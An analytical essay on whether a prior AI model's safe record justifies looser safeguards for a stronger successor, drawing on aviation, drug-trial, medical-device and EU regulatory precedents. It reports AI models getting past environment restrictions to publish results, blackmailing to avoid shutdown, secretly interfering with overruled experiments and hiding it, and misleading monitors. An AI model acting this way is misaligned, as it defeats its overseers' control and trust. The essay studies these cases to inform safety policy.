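In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues gave small models extra training on tasks they could not yet do, and used the results to estimate when larger models would do those tasks without it. In some cases the method worked for models trained with up to four times as much computation. That is useful warning, but a new generation of models may be trained with more than four times the computation of the last.

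### The jump in hacking ability

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is the best recent test case. Anthropic called it a "step-change" in finding and exploiting software flaws in its system card. The company had earlier asked Claude Opus 4.6 to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into exploits, programs that use a flaw to do something unauthorised. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. In a formal version of the test, with several of the browser's defences removed, Mythos Preview succeeded far more often. It could use four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably.

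Almost all the successful runs relied on the same two flaws. A fairly small gain in skill might have been enough to exploit them, which would explain part of the very large difference in scores. But Mythos Preview also beat the older models after Anthropic removed the two flaws from the test.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw a pattern similar to the one in the table. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes continued improvement on self-contained hacking puzzles and significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. The model completed all 32 steps of one simulation in three of ten attempts, according to *Mythos*, a commentary by the security company Truesec. If the steps were independent and equally hard, this would imply a success rate of about 96% per step. A model with a 90% success rate per step would finish only about 3% of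 the time and would have a 71% chance of failing all ten attempts, so it would probably appear to lack the ability altogether. The simulated network had no active defenders, so three out of ten is a poor estimate of how the model would do against a well-protected company.

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, compiles the public evidence and treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. It combines about fifteen tests, most of them about exploits, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

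On that trend, a model this good at writing exploits was due in about November, so the jump was a surprise in timing. It would still have been serious for a developer that had planned its safeguards around the trend, because the developer would have needed them seven months early.

The evidence on finding flaws is more ambiguous. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 large organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws, so the increase may be due as much to more searching as to better models. The start-up AISLE says some small, freely available models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than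 earlier tools. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. It thinks Mythos Preview's advantage is mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws matter.

To an expert, these are differences of degree. An unnamed source in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) makes a similar point, saying that Mythos finds more with a weaker prompt, where older models needed detailed instructions. But for someone who could never have written those instructions, this may determine whether they can find a flaw at all.

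The release of GPT-5.5 did not lead to a catastrophe, but that is evidence about a model noticeably weaker than Mythos Preview. Some people cited the release to dismiss the alarm over Mythos Preview, because GPT-5.5 had matched it on a range of tests. Epoch AI shows that the two models were less alike than those results suggested. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as capable as GPT-5.5, while the version that Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Several of the tests were also close to saturated, with both models scoring near the maximum, so they could not measure the difference between the models.

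### Better behaved, but riskier

Anthropic thought Mythos Preview was both its best-aligned model and its riskiest, partly because a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves and partly because people use it differently. The company compared the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who may be more careful than a novice but still put clients in greater danger, because people hire seasoned guides for harder climbs in more remote places.

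Anthropic's staff gave Mythos Preview more access than its predecessors and checked on it less often, because it was so reliable. If a new model misbehaves half as often per task as the old one, but people give it five times as many unsupervised tasks, there will be two and a half times as many unsupervised incidents. A good record can therefore increase the danger, because it leads people to watch less closely. Supervision also becomes less effective, since a more capable model often uses methods that ordinary users find harder to follow.

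Anthropic learned about Mythos Preview's main fault by using the model internally. An early version had passed a 24-hour alignment review, the first that the company had held before letting staff use a model widely. Anthropic then saw a few dozen significant incidents during internal use. Most involved reckless ways of finishing a difficult task, and in rare cases the model seemed to hide what it had done. The company admits that it did not know how risky these early versions were when it first deployed them. Its automated audits struggled to imitate long sessions on a networked computer, where the incidents occurred.

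Nearly all the incidents involved early versions of Mythos Preview, and Anthropic believes that changes in training greatly improved the final version. Even the early versions had done better than Opus 4.6 on tests that measured only the model's inclinations. Someone who compared only those results would have expected Mythos Preview to cause fewer problems than Opus 4.6.

### OpenAI's long-running model

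OpenAI had a similar experience with a model designed to work alone for very long periods, the one that disproved a famous conjecture by Paul Erdős in May 2026. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that earlier models generally stopped and reported back when they ran into a restriction, but when staff began using this one, it often kept trying. In one case it spent about an hour getting past the limits on its environment so that it could publish a result outside the company, a part of the task that earlier models had given up on. In another case, each step looked acceptable on its own, but nobody would have approved the whole sequence.

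A difference in degree, such as greater persistence, can produce an outcome that looks entirely new. If each attempt to get around a restriction has a 1% chance of working, a model that tries three times has a 3% chance of succeeding, and one that tries 300 times has a 95% chance. The restriction may have seemed secure for years only because no model had kept trying to get around it.

OpenAI's existing tests missed these failures, but staff noticed them because only a limited group had access and the company was monitoring their use. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It had found that its models became worse at remembering their instructions during long tasks, so it trained this one to remember them. It also added a monitor that examines a whole sequence of actions and can stop the session. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations where the model had misbehaved,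 the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access.

The case gives optimists a good example of learning from deployment. OpenAI found the faults while few people were using the model and made improvements that experience with older models had not suggested. Sceptics can reply that the older models' record was least useful where the new model differed from them. If OpenAI had dropped its monitoring because no earlier model had got past the restrictions, it might not have noticed when this one did.

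The damage was small, but some of the effects could not be undone. OpenAI quickly withdrew the published result, but other people had already seen it and built on it. This did no harm because the result was a better way to train a small language model. Publishing stolen data or dangerous instructions in the same way would be much worse.

By 20 July, OpenAI had seen no serious attempt to get around its safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access, but this was a short record from a small group of users. The next day, the company disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, which had happened in a different setting, during a series of hacking tests.

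### Where the next model changed little

A model can improve greatly in one field and only slightly in another. In chemistry and biology, Anthropic judged Mythos Preview more capable than its predecessors but "effectively similar" for the purposes of its overall risk assessment. Outside experts found the model very good at combining published knowledge but weaker at anything that needed a new approach. It overcomplicated its plans and was poor at telling which were feasible. In a trial that asked for a plan for a catastrophic biological attack, neither the model nor the biology graduates who took part produced one without critical flaws. Experts could consistently produce largely feasible plans.

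Experience with Opus 4.6 was therefore a better guide to the new model's biological risks than to its hacking risks. Developers can use that record for one harm and disregard it for another, as long as they have measured the relevant abilities separately.

However, models can improve a great deal without a change in their risk rating, because the rating changes only when a model crosses a threshold. Mythos Preview was the first model to nearly match leading experts in one test of designing biological sequences. When Anthropic assessed Mythos 5 in June, it found its judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models. It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

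Hacking ability showed the opposite pattern, a big jump followed by smaller steps. On a test of complete attacks developed by the company Irregular, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 16.6% of runs, Mythos Preview in 29.2% and Mythos 5 in 36.7%, according to figures that Epoch AI collected. Anthropic told Axios that it trains many exploratory models it doesn't intend to release. One of them, Model 2, was also a smaller step than Mythos Preview. But Mowshowitz points out that the jump to Mythos Preview was as large as several ordinary releases combined, so a much smaller step could still be a large advance.

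These smaller steps are evidence for continuity, but how reassuring they are depends on what causes the jumps. Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's unusual gains to specific advances by human researchers, and interviewed the people involved to confirm that the AI models of the time had not helped them significantly. It shared some of the details with outside reviewers but did not publish them. If jumps come from discoveries like these, they will arrive irregularly, and two small steps in a row are weak evidence that the third will be small.

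### Whether good behaviour carries over

A large gain in ability would matter less if developers could count on good behaviour to carry over to new models and new settings, but it does not always carry over to new settings. In fictional test scenarios in 2025, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why*, a 2026 Anthropic study by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, traces this largely to a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations and included almost no examples of a model using software tools to act on its own. That training had been enough while people mostly chatted with the models, but the models' good record in conversation was a poor guide to how they would behave as agents.

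The researchers then compared ways to close the gap. They first trained a model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted temptations very like those in the tests, but this reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with a larger set of examples. Conversations in which the AI advised a user facing an ethical dilemma worked equally well with one twenty-eighth as much text.

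The training examples that resembled the tests lowered the rate of misbehaviour on those tests without improving the model's results on separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes bad behaviour harder to detect while doing little to reduce it in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained partly in this way, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. A clean result on a test that resembles the training examples may therefore be a poor guide to how the model behaves elsewhere.

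Other training generalised better. Anthropic trained models on documents about its constitution (its statement of how Claude should behave) and on stories about AIs that act well. Neither resembled the tests, but together they reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment, and such improvements generally lasted through later training. Most of these experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 or Haiku 4.5, which were much weaker than the models of late 2026.

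In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is evidence that a training method can carry over to a larger model, but it doesn't show that a larger model will behave well because a smaller one did. Researchers also already knew how to measure all ten kinds of failure.

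Lindsey (2026), a member of Anthropic's interpretability team, is more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has similarly reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor that reads only the written reasoning may flag fewer problems in a newer model just because the model writes down less of its thinking.

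Anthropic made substantial progress on the old blackmail tests, but researchers who looked for other failures soon found them. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which AI agents secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud, mislabelled data and coached people to disclose confidential information. In one scenario, a model works in an AI laboratory where its managers have overruled its objection to an experiment. Lynch and colleagues ran this scenario 20 times with each of 12 models and counted how often a model interfered with the experiment without permission.

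Claude Opus 4.5 interfered in 8 of its 20 runs, Opus 4.6 in 13, Opus 4.7 in 2 and Opus 4.8 in 5. In every case the model told the team what it had done. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference as large as 13 against 2. But Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these results, because 20 runs per model is a small sample and because they developed the scenario by trying it on particular models, especially Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The figures don't fit the simple idea that models get steadily worse as they get stronger, and they are also some evidence against the idea that each model behaves much like the one before it.

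The most serious behaviour was concentrated in one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which interfered in 19 runs and concealed it in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro's outputs also mentioned most often that it might be in a test, so its behaviour in real work could differ.

A person can consistently be satisfied with present models and worried about later ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (posting as evhub, 2025) called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but said he remained very worried about the future. If developers must do new alignment work whenever models gain new abilities or people use them in new ways, the present models' good behaviour shows that developers have done that work so far.

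### Measuring the gap before release

A developer can use an old model's record sensibly only if it knows how far the new model has moved. Anthropic tried to measure this for Mythos Preview by adapting a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and colleagues. The method places models and tests on one scale. In simplified form, a model of ability a has the following chance of success on a test of difficulty d:

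1 / (1 + e^(d − a)).

A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty succeeds half the time. Anthropic fitted the abilities and difficulties to results from about 300 models and hundreds of tests, which gave each model one score even though no model had taken every test. It then compared how fast its models' best score had risen before and after a chosen date. Progress was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast afterward, depending on the date.

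Mythos Preview's score was uncertain because few tests were hard enough to measure the model precisely. Under the formula, a model three points above a test's difficulty scores 95% and one five points above it scores 99%, so a handful of badly written questions could hide even a large difference in capability. Anthropic also said it did not know whether the faster trend would continue. In a 2026 METR study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

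An overall score also averages across fields, so it would have understated Mythos Preview's advance in hacking if the model had advanced less elsewhere. To judge how far an old record applies to a particular harm, developers need to measure the abilities that harm requires. For long tasks, they should also measure how far each attempt gets. A model that succeeds at 80% of steps has an 89% chance of completing none of ten 20-step tasks, and a model that succeeds at 90% of steps still has a 27% chance. Both may score zero, although the second is much closer to being able to do the tasks.

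The version a developer tests also matters. Outside testers assessed the hacking ability of an early version of Mythos Preview, and its results were still improving when it reached the testers' limit on how much text it could process. Anthropic therefore treated the results as a lower bound. The relevant comparison is between the old model and the version people will use, with the tools and computing budget they will give it.

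Developers can get an earlier but cruder estimate from pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any later training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that loss can forecast a model's strength after pre-training. But it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in what they can do. Developers probably could not have predicted the persistence of OpenAI's long-running model from its loss, because the company had trained it specifically for long tasks.

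None of these measures shows how a model will choose to act. To compare that, a developer can put the old and new models through the same situations, including long tasks with realistic access. OpenAI's replays are one way to do this, although a model may not repeat its earlier behaviour because of chance and imperfect reconstruction. The number of runs limits what such a comparison can find. Anthropic's monitoring detected clear attempts by early versions of Mythos Preview to cover up wrongdoing in fewer than one in a million coding sessions. By the rule of three, a developer would need about three million test runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million event even once. The developer will therefore probably find the rarest differences between two models only after people have begun to use the new one, and only if it is still monitoring the models.

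## Rules under which a good record earns looser safeguards

A developer that has measured how its new model differs from the old one still has to decide what to do about its safeguards. That decision depends on costs as well as risks. Let Δp be the probability of harm that removing a safeguard would add over some period, L the loss if the harm occurs, and C the cost of keeping the safeguard for that period. Removing it pays only if

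Δp × L < C, or equivalently Δp < C/L.

If a catastrophe would cost 10,000 times as much as the safeguard, the break-even probability is 1 in 10,000. After twenty clean releases, a risk of up to 14% per release is still plausible, which is about 1,400 times the break-even probability.

| Loss compared with the cost of the safeguard | Break-even probability | Clean trials needed to show that the risk is lower |
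|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10% | About 30 |
| 100 times | 1% | About 300 |
| 10,000 times | 0.01% | About 30,000 |

The risk is still too high if the decision uses a generous best estimate instead of the 14% upper bound. Haldane's formula, which starts from a 50% chance that the risk is exactly zero, puts the risk after 20 safe releases at 1/22², or 1 in 484. That is about 20 times the break-even probability. The estimate would reach 1 in 10,000 only after 98 safe releases, and the formula assumes that every release carries the same risk.

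Δp also depends on the risk without the safeguard, and a developer can learn little about that risk from a record built up while the safeguard was on. Learning more requires another method, such as having experts attack an unprotected copy of the model in a closed setting.

People also disagree about C. Someone who thinks a biology filter delays new medicines might put its cost ten times higher, which raises the break-even probability to 1 in 1,000. Twenty releases can't establish that the probability of harm is below that level either, though good tests might.

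A developer deciding for itself may also use too small an L. If it would bear only 1% of the loss from a catastrophe but the whole cost of the safeguard, its break-even probability in the main example is 1 in 100, while society's is 1 in 10,000. This is one reason to have outside rules. British safety law deliberately favours caution. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) describes the law's principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which requires an operator to keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be disproportionate to the benefit. If a regulator took "disproportionate" to mean more than three times the benefit, the developer could drop the safeguard only if Δp was below 1 in 30,000.

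The same rule gives a very different answer for small, frequent harms. Suppose a filter against bad tax advice costs users $50,000 a month in lost usefulness, and each bad answer costs $500 to put right. Removing the filter is worthwhile if it lets through fewer than 100 extra bad answers a month. The developer can test this by switching the filter off for a random tenth of users for a month and counting the extra bad answers. At the break-even rate, it should see about ten, and the chance of seeing two or fewer would be only 0.3%. If it sees two, it can remove the filter for everyone. If it sees 30, it can switch the filter back on after about $15,000 of damage. A similar trial with a filter against biological weapons would risk the harm the filter is meant to prevent, and would almost certainly end with a count of zero whether or not the filter was needed.

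### Longer routes for twin-engine airliners

Aviation regulators loosened a rule meant to prevent a rare catastrophe, the failure of both engines, by using the record of a more common event, the failure of one. An American rule from the age of piston engines required twin-engine airliners to stay within 60 minutes of a suitable airport at single-engine speed, because after one engine failed, the other might fail before the crew could land. Jet engines proved far more reliable, and in 1985 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to approve longer diversions under a system known as ETOPS.

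Double engine failures from unrelated causes are too rare to count, so the FAA counted in-flight shutdowns of single engines. The table shows the rates that US rules now require across the world fleet. The last column is a simplified calculation for a ten-hour flight that is always at the maximum distance from an airport. For example, at 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, the chance that either engine stops is 2 × 10 × 0.00002 = 0.0004, and the chance that the other stops during a three-hour diversion is 3 × 0.00002 = 0.00006. The product is about 1 in 42 million.

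| Maximum diversion | Available from | Shutdowns allowed per 1,000 engine-hours | Chance of losing both engines to unrelated faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 1985 | 0.05 | 1 in 10 million |
| 180 minutes | 1988 | 0.02 | 1 in 42 million |
| 330 minutes | 2011 (Boeing 777) | 0.01 | 1 in 91 million |

Airlines won longer routes by meeting a stricter standard, and the standard rose faster than the exposure.

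The required record was long enough to be informative. To qualify for 180 minutes through service experience, an aircraft-engine combination normally needs at least 250,000 engine-hours. At the permitted rate, about five shutdowns would be expected in that time. If the true rate were two and a half times higher, the chance of seeing five or fewer would be only 1.5%. The record applies to that combination, so it doesn't automatically carry over to a new engine on an old aircraft. An airline also had to show that it could maintain and operate the aircraft, typically through a year's experience at one stage before it moved to the next.

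Regulators have disagreed about whether tests can replace experience. In 1995 the FAA allowed the Boeing 777 to fly routes up to 180 minutes from a diversion airport from its first day in service, based on its design and a test programme that included 1,000 flight cycles. European regulators at first allowed only 120 minutes and asked airlines for a year of experience before extending the limit.

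The FAA can also tighten the limit again. If an airline's engine shutdown rate over 12 months exceeds a set level, the airline must investigate and report to the FAA within 30 days. In 2018 the FAA cut the limit for some Boeing 787s from 330 minutes to 140, after engineers found cracked compressor blades in their Rolls-Royce engines. If one engine stopped, the crew would have to run the other at high thrust for hours, which could make its blades vibrate and break. Because the two failures were no longer independent, their probabilities could not be multiplied as in the table.

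AI developers could look for a similar component to count. Suppose a model takes a seriously unauthorised action in one session in 100,000, and monitoring misses one such action in 100. If the failures are independent, one session in ten million has a seriously unauthorised action that nobody stops. A developer can measure both rates, but it would also have to check whether the same cause can produce both failures, because Claude Mythos 5's claim that everything was simulated misled a monitor as well.

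### Raising the dose in planned steps

Unlike the patient who kept doubling an experimental drug, doctors who run early trials decide before they begin when they will stop raising the dose. In a common design for cancer drugs, called 3+3, they give a low dose to three patients and watch for serious side effects over a set period. If none of the three has one, the next group gets a higher dose. If one does, three more patients take the same dose, and the doctors raise it only if none of those three has one. If two or more patients at the same dose have serious side effects, the doctors stop raising it.

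If a dose causes serious side effects in a fraction p of patients, the probability of moving up is

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³.

The first term covers no bad reactions in the first three patients, and the second covers one bad reaction in the first three and none in the next three. A dose that harms 10% of patients passes 91% of the time, and one that harms half passes 17% of the time. A dose that kills 1% of patients would pass 99.9% of the time. The design can find common side effects but is nearly useless for rare ones, so drug makers must run much larger trials later.

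In a dose-escalation trial, only the dose changes. Traditional plans also shrink the percentage increase as the dose rises, from 100% to 67%, 50%, 40% and then 33%, because a harmful dose is more likely to be close. AI developers have no unit comparable to a dose. They can limit the increase in training computation, but the same increase may produce a small gain in one ability and a large gain in another.

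Planned steps can still fail. In January 2016, a trial in Rennes, France, gave healthy volunteers an experimental drug called BIA 10-2474. More than 80 people had taken it without serious harm, in single doses of up to 100 mg or repeated daily doses of up to 20 mg. The next group took 50 mg every day. On the fifth day, one man fell ill and went to hospital. The next morning, staff gave the others another dose. The man died, and several of the others suffered neurological injuries. The earlier record included no repeated doses this high.

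The sponsor ended the trial, and in 2017 the European Medicines Agency revised its guidance on first trials in people. The agency now asks researchers to define stopping rules in advance and plan to review the data before each dose increase. The lack of bad results at lower doses was a reason to try the next dose, but researchers still needed to respond promptly to the first bad result at that dose.

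### Clearance by likeness to an older device

American medical-device law contains something close to the continuity argument. Under section 510(k) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a company can sell many kinds of device without a full approval if it shows that the new one is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use. Their technology may differ if the difference raises no new kind of safety question and data show that the new device is as safe and effective as the old one. The regulator therefore mainly examines how similar the devices are, often through laboratory tests and without patient trials.

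The ASR XL, an artificial hip made by DePuy, shows the weakness of the method. The Food and Drug Administration cleared it without a clinical study. Its metal ball moved in a metal cup, and in some patients the surfaces shed metal particles that damaged the surrounding tissue. In a 2013 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced its predecessors through 95 devices over more than five decades. Some early metal-on-metal predecessors had gone out of use because too many failed.

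DePuy recalled the hip in 2010, after British data showed that about 13% of patients needed another operation within five years. By then surgeons had implanted some 93,000 ASR hips of two related types worldwide. In 2011 an Institute of Medicine committee concluded that 510(k) clearance does not establish that a device is safe or effective, partly because nobody had systematically assessed the safety or effectiveness of many of the original devices. In 2016 the FDA stopped accepting similarity to an earlier device as sufficient for metal-on-metal total hips and required full approval.

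A chain of comparisons also weakens when a product early in the chain is recalled. Boston Scientific recalled its ProteGen sling, a mesh for treating incontinence, in 1999. The FDA had already cleared other slings by comparison with it, and the recall did not automatically cancel those clearances. Those slings may have been better than ProteGen, but one of the reasons for accepting them no longer held.

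Clearing devices by their likeness to earlier ones is still useful, because a full trial of every new bandage or thermometer would delay many harmless improvements, and most cleared devices cause no scandal. The method is safest when good clinical evidence supports the original device and regulators compare the new device with that original as well as with its most recent predecessor.

### Software with a service history

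IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, lets engineers use a good service history as evidence under the heading "proven in use". The component must have a limited, clearly specified function, and the record must cover a specific configuration. Past conditions of use must be the same as the new ones or sufficiently close.

The standard's guidance on statistical evidence uses the rule of three. At the highest safety level, software in continuous operation must have fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. To be 95% confident that it meets this limit, engineers need 300 million failure-free hours. They also need to be sure that somebody would have detected any failure, so even a long record doesn't qualify if monitoring was poor.

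If engineers change the software, they must analyse what the change could affect and repeat the relevant checks. The hours accumulated by the old version do not automatically count towards the new one. If experience reveals a dangerous fault, engineers must reassess the claim that the component is proven. These restrictions would exclude most uses of an old AI model's record, because a new model replaces nearly all the numbers that determine its behaviour and has a broad function.

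The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine from the 1980s, illustrates the mistake such restrictions are meant to prevent. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, reused software from earlier machines but left out some of the hardware that had independently blocked dangerous doses. Between 1985 and 1987, the machine gave six people massive overdoses, some of them fatal. Investigators later found one of the software faults in the older Therac-20 too, where it had only blown fuses because the hardware stopped the beam. The software's good record had depended on hardware the company later left out. Users of the Therac-25 eventually had to install hardware protection.

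### The European rule for similar models

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a rule of this kind. Developers can follow the code voluntarily to show that they comply with parts of the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most advanced models, reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) calls this reasoning a comparative argument and says it needs evidence that the reference model is a fair one and that differences in scope or data have not biased the result.

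Under the Code, a developer first needs a safe reference model, and three conditions apply:

- The model went on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or it has been through a full risk assessment, the developer has judged its risks acceptable, and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
- The developer knows enough about the model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a developer's own models.
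- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three more:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the harm could happen.
- On relevant up-to-date benchmarks, the new model scores no higher than the reference, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
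- No known difference between the models, including in their safeguards, could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and there is no other reason to expect one.

The developer must leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error and missing information, and must justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office. It makes the comparison separately for each kind of risk. For a model like Claude Mythos Preview, a developer might have an arguable case for relief on biological risk but would have none on hacking.

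If a model qualifies for a given risk, the developer need not arrange independent outside evaluations for that risk or give outside evaluators free access to the model after release. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly update of its report. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that the developer need not publish a summary for such a model. The Code still requires safeguards that keep the risk acceptable.

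*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the hypothetical example of Anthropic training its Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models at once. If Anthropic can show that Opus, the largest, is safe, and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has little more to do for them. This uses evidence about a stronger model to judge weaker ones safe, which is the opposite of citing weaker models' records to reassure people about a stronger one.

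A clean record alone doesn't earn looser safeguards under the Code, though it nearly does for older models. A model sold before July 2025 can serve as a reference without a full assessment, as long as its developer has no reasonable grounds to doubt its safety. This exception does limited harm because a model that relies on it can't be materially more capable than one from mid-2025.

The benchmark condition is more open to abuse because the official text requires "relevant" benchmarks without naming any. The Future of Life Institute's online edition of the chapter, *Safety & Security Chapter*, is worded slightly differently and requires tests of both general abilities and those specific to the risk. That requirement is safer because a general test alone could have made Anthropic's Model 2 and Mythos 5 look more alike than they were.

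Minor gains could also add up over a chain of models, as small changes did with artificial hips. The Code limits this by requiring a full assessment of any newer reference model. A model that skipped outside evaluation arguably hasn't been fully assessed, and so could not serve as the next reference, but the appendix on similar models leaves this open to interpretation.

If a reference model loses its status, the Code gives the developer six months to find another or complete the checks it skipped. That is better than how the 510(k) system handles the same problem, but six months is a long time in an industry where Anthropic went from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5 in about four months.

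The Code also lists a near miss involving a model or a similar one as an example of grounds for updating a risk report. Developers must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, so the rule would not have required Anthropic to report the January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6 until after it found the break-in in August.

On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the underlying law. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, and it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, objects that developers still partly define what counts as safe, which evaluation is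 conclusive and when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy to make them disclose these choices. Her objection applies to the rule on similar models, since the developer chooses the reference model, the benchmarks and the margin.

### Comparison with other companies' models

A developer may compare its model with a rival's model instead of with its own earlier one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's framework, which says that a release is less likely to add much risk if another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. The framework also lists "the historical incidence and severity of related events" among the factors to consider, so a clean record can count directly in the assessment.

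The comparison makes some sense because the decision rule concerns added risk. If attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, a filter on one more model prevents less harm. But if five developers reason this way, the least careful one sets the standard for the other four. The evaluation similarly criticizes the approach for tying safety to industry practice rather than to an absolute level of risk. It also notes that Google DeepMind gives no numerical confidence level or safety margin for deciding what is acceptable.

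The Code has a similar but narrower exception. A developer need not protect a model's weights against theft if anyone can download the weights of a more capable model. The comparison is more convincing here because a thief would gain little.

### ChatGPT's mental-health limits

When OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it would loosen ChatGPT's mental-health limits, Sam Altman's statement included no figures as evidence. The limits had been in force only for "the past few weeks", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to let ChatGPT respond more like a real person*, so OpenAI had hardly any record to cite.

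OpenAI published some evidence two weeks later. It estimated that about 0.15% of users in a given week, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also reported that its updated model gave unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations 65–80% less often. A death is irreversible, but such conversations are frequent enough for a company to measure whether its answers are improving. This was much better evidence than a few weeks without incident, although it came from OpenAI's own tests and graders and appeared after the announcement.

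Altman had also promised to allow erotica for verified adults from December. In January 2026, members of OpenAI's advisory council on well-being warned that such conversations might encourage emotional attachment to the chatbot and that minors might gain access. NDTV's *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT Adult Mode Amid Concerns Over Suicide Cases*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI's system for estimating users' ages mistook minors for adults in about 12% of tests.

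OpenAI delayed the feature twice and shelved it indefinitely in March after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reported that the company first wanted to research the effects of explicit conversations and emotional attachment. OpenAI had previously blocked the kind of use the feature would have allowed, so ChatGPT's general record was no help with this decision. The 12% figure did help, because it measured the safeguard on which the relaxation depended.

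OpenAI later added other protections. It had introduced parental controls in September 2025, and *An update on our mental health-related work* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that adult users would soon be able to name a trusted contact. In August 2026 OpenAI began rolling out a stricter mode for teenagers and enrolling young users automatically (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*). In October it announced tighter limits on information about weapons and past mass attacks, some of them for users of any age (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). These changes don't show that the 2025 relaxation did harm, because OpenAI faced lawsuits and political pressure throughout, and a company can reasonably loosen limits for adults while tightening them for children.

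### Claude Fable 5's filters

Anthropic gave a fuller account when it narrowed the biology filter on Claude Fable 5 in August 2026. It published a figure for the benefit, an 85% fall in diversions, but none for the danger, saying only that it had verified that the new filter would "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. Outsiders could therefore see the reduction in the decision rule's C but not the size of Δp.

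The missing figure is the increase in the share of dangerous requests that get past the filter. Suppose that 100 people a year each make one serious attempt to get help with a biological weapon, and that 1% of those who get past the filter would go on to carry out an attack. If the new filter misses an extra fraction x of such requests, the added probability of an attack in a year is about

100 × x × 0.01 = x.

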